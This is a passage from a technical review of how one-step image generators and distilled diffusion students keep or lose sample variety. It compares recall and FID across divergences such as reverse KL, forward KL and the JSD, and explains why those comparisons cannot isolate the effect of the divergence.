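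MeanFlow is a useful comparison because it has no discriminator. It learns by regression to turn noise into an image in one step, yet its recall is below StyleGAN-XL's. Lin, Shi and colleagues attributed the low recall to the squared error, which makes the network average over the different kinds of image within a class and favour the common ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because following the exact average direction in many tiny steps would reproduce the data distribution with every mode in proportion. Still, splitting each class into clusters and conditioning the network on the cluster raised MeanFlow's recall from 0.435 to 0.488. In their experiments, taking more steps could improve FID while recall stayed flat or fell slightly.

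*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) reports higher recalls, of 0.60 to 0.67, for several other recent one-step models. On CIFAR-10, *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) reports a recall of 0.80 for a one-step model, against 0.60 for the next best method and 0.57 for a diffusion model that takes 100 steps. The one-step model belongs to a family trained by finding the generated sample nearest to each real image and moving it closer. Real images in a neglected mode therefore affect the generator directly, whereas a GAN's generator receives gradients only at its own samples.

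Recent GANs have improved on StyleGAN-XL's FID of 2.30. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reached 2.18 on ImageNet, and *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached 1.94 with a 112-layer network. We can't determine from these scores whether recall has improved as well.

### One-step students of diffusion models

Diffusion models are slow because they run a large network many times for each image. Distillation uses the diffusion model as a teacher to train a student network that produces similar images in one or a few steps. Adversarial losses have become common in distillation, and the survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes systems that use them for images, video and super-resolution.

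Distribution matching distillation (DMD) minimises reverse KL between the student and the teacher. This requires each distribution's score, the gradient of its log density. The teacher supplies its own score, and a separate network learns the student's score from the student's samples. The difference between the two scores is the gradient of the log density ratio, so it moves samples in the same direction as a GAN with an optimal discriminator.

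Xu and colleagues extended this method to other f-divergences by multiplying the score difference by a weight. With $u$ now standing for the teacher's density divided by the student's, the weight is $u^2f''(u)$, the same strength as in the f-GAN update that lowers the bound. They estimated the ratio with a GAN discriminator and added a GAN loss to every version. Their recall figures are the closest thing to a modern test of the JSD on images:

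| Training | FID, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | FID, ImageNet-64 | Recall, ImageNet-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.79 | 0.63 | 2.35 | 0.68 |
| Reverse KL | 2.13 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| Softened reverse KL | 2.21 | 0.60 | – | – |
| JSD | 2.00 | 0.62 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.99 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Forward KL | 1.92 | 0.62 | 1.21 | 0.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the two most mode-seeking divergences have the lowest recall, as theory predicts. But recall varies by only 0.03 across all the divergences, and the JSD ties with forward KL. On ImageNet-64, the JSD has slightly higher recall than both KL divergences. These differences are smaller than the 0.04 gap between the two published measurements of StyleGAN-XL, though comparisons within one paper should be more consistent. The results don't suggest that the JSD loses more modes than forward KL in this setting.

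The ImageNet-64 results also show that models with the same FID can differ in recall. The JSD student and a GAN-only student from earlier work both have an FID of 1.16, but the GAN-only student has a recall of 0.60 instead of 0.66.

Xu and colleagues measured the similarity among images in a batch generated by text-to-image models, where lower similarity means more variety. On captions from the COCO dataset, the similarity with weak guidance was 0.50 for reverse KL and 0.49 for the JSD. With strong guidance, it was 0.67 for reverse KL and 0.65 for the JSD. Changing the guidance changed the similarity at least eight times as much as changing the divergence did.

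The GAN loss also had a larger effect on FID than the choice of divergence did. On CIFAR-10, adding it reduced FID from 4.07 to 2.13 for reverse KL and from 3.76 to 1.92 for forward KL. Its effect on variety is less clear. *Continuous Adversarial MeanFlow for Few-Step Generative Adaptation from Any Parameterization* (2026) added an adversarial loss when adapting few-step models to photographs of birds and cars. Average precision rose from 0.53 to 0.65 and recall fell from 0.66 to 0.63, but coverage rose from 0.65 to 0.78. Recall and coverage both measure variety, but they can move in opposite directions because thinly spread samples can give high recall but low coverage.

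Several papers from 2026 still blame reverse KL for students' loss of variety. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) argues that reverse KL can't recover a missing mode because it averages over the student's own samples. This is a sound objection to the training signal but, as with GANs, it applies equally to forward KL. *FlashMol* (2026), which generates molecules, adds a JSD term to reverse KL to increase diversity. *sDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a term based on optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance. Its students produced more varied samples than DMD2, a version of DMD with a GAN loss.

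A student can also recover variety without any change to its distillation loss. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) found that few-step students lose most of their diversity in the first denoising step. Training a small add-on for that step, with the rest of the student frozen, raised a measure of diversity by 48.3% and lowered FID from 40.22 to 34.65. The later steps could still produce varied images when given varied inputs. These results show that the student could still generate the missing variety, although the divergence may still have caused the original drop in diversity.

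### Why these comparisons cannot isolate the divergence

In distillation, the student usually starts from the teacher's weights, so it begins with much of the teacher's variety. The comparison therefore measures how well each loss preserves modes rather than whether it can find them from scratch, as a GAN must. Adding noise to the samples also makes separate modes overlap, which gives every divergence a more useful gradient than on clean images.

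Another complication is that every student in Xu and colleagues' main comparison was trained with a GAN loss as well as its named divergence. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, trained students with the two losses separately on ImageNet. With all noise levels equally likely, FID was 2.29 for reverse KL and 2.43 for the adversarial loss. Removing the lowest 30% of noise levels raised the adversarial student's FID to 9.98, and removing the highest 30% made its training fail. For FID, at least, the choice of noise levels mattered far more than the choice between the two losses.

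Xu and colleagues cap the estimated density ratio at a maximum value to keep training stable, which also changes the divergences themselves. Forward KL's weight is the ratio $u$, so above the cap it becomes constant, like the weight of reverse KL. The corresponding $f''(u)$ then falls as $1/u^2$, so $f(u)/u$ approaches a finite limit. Capped forward KL therefore no longer has the unbounded penalty for a missing mode that made forward KL mode-covering.
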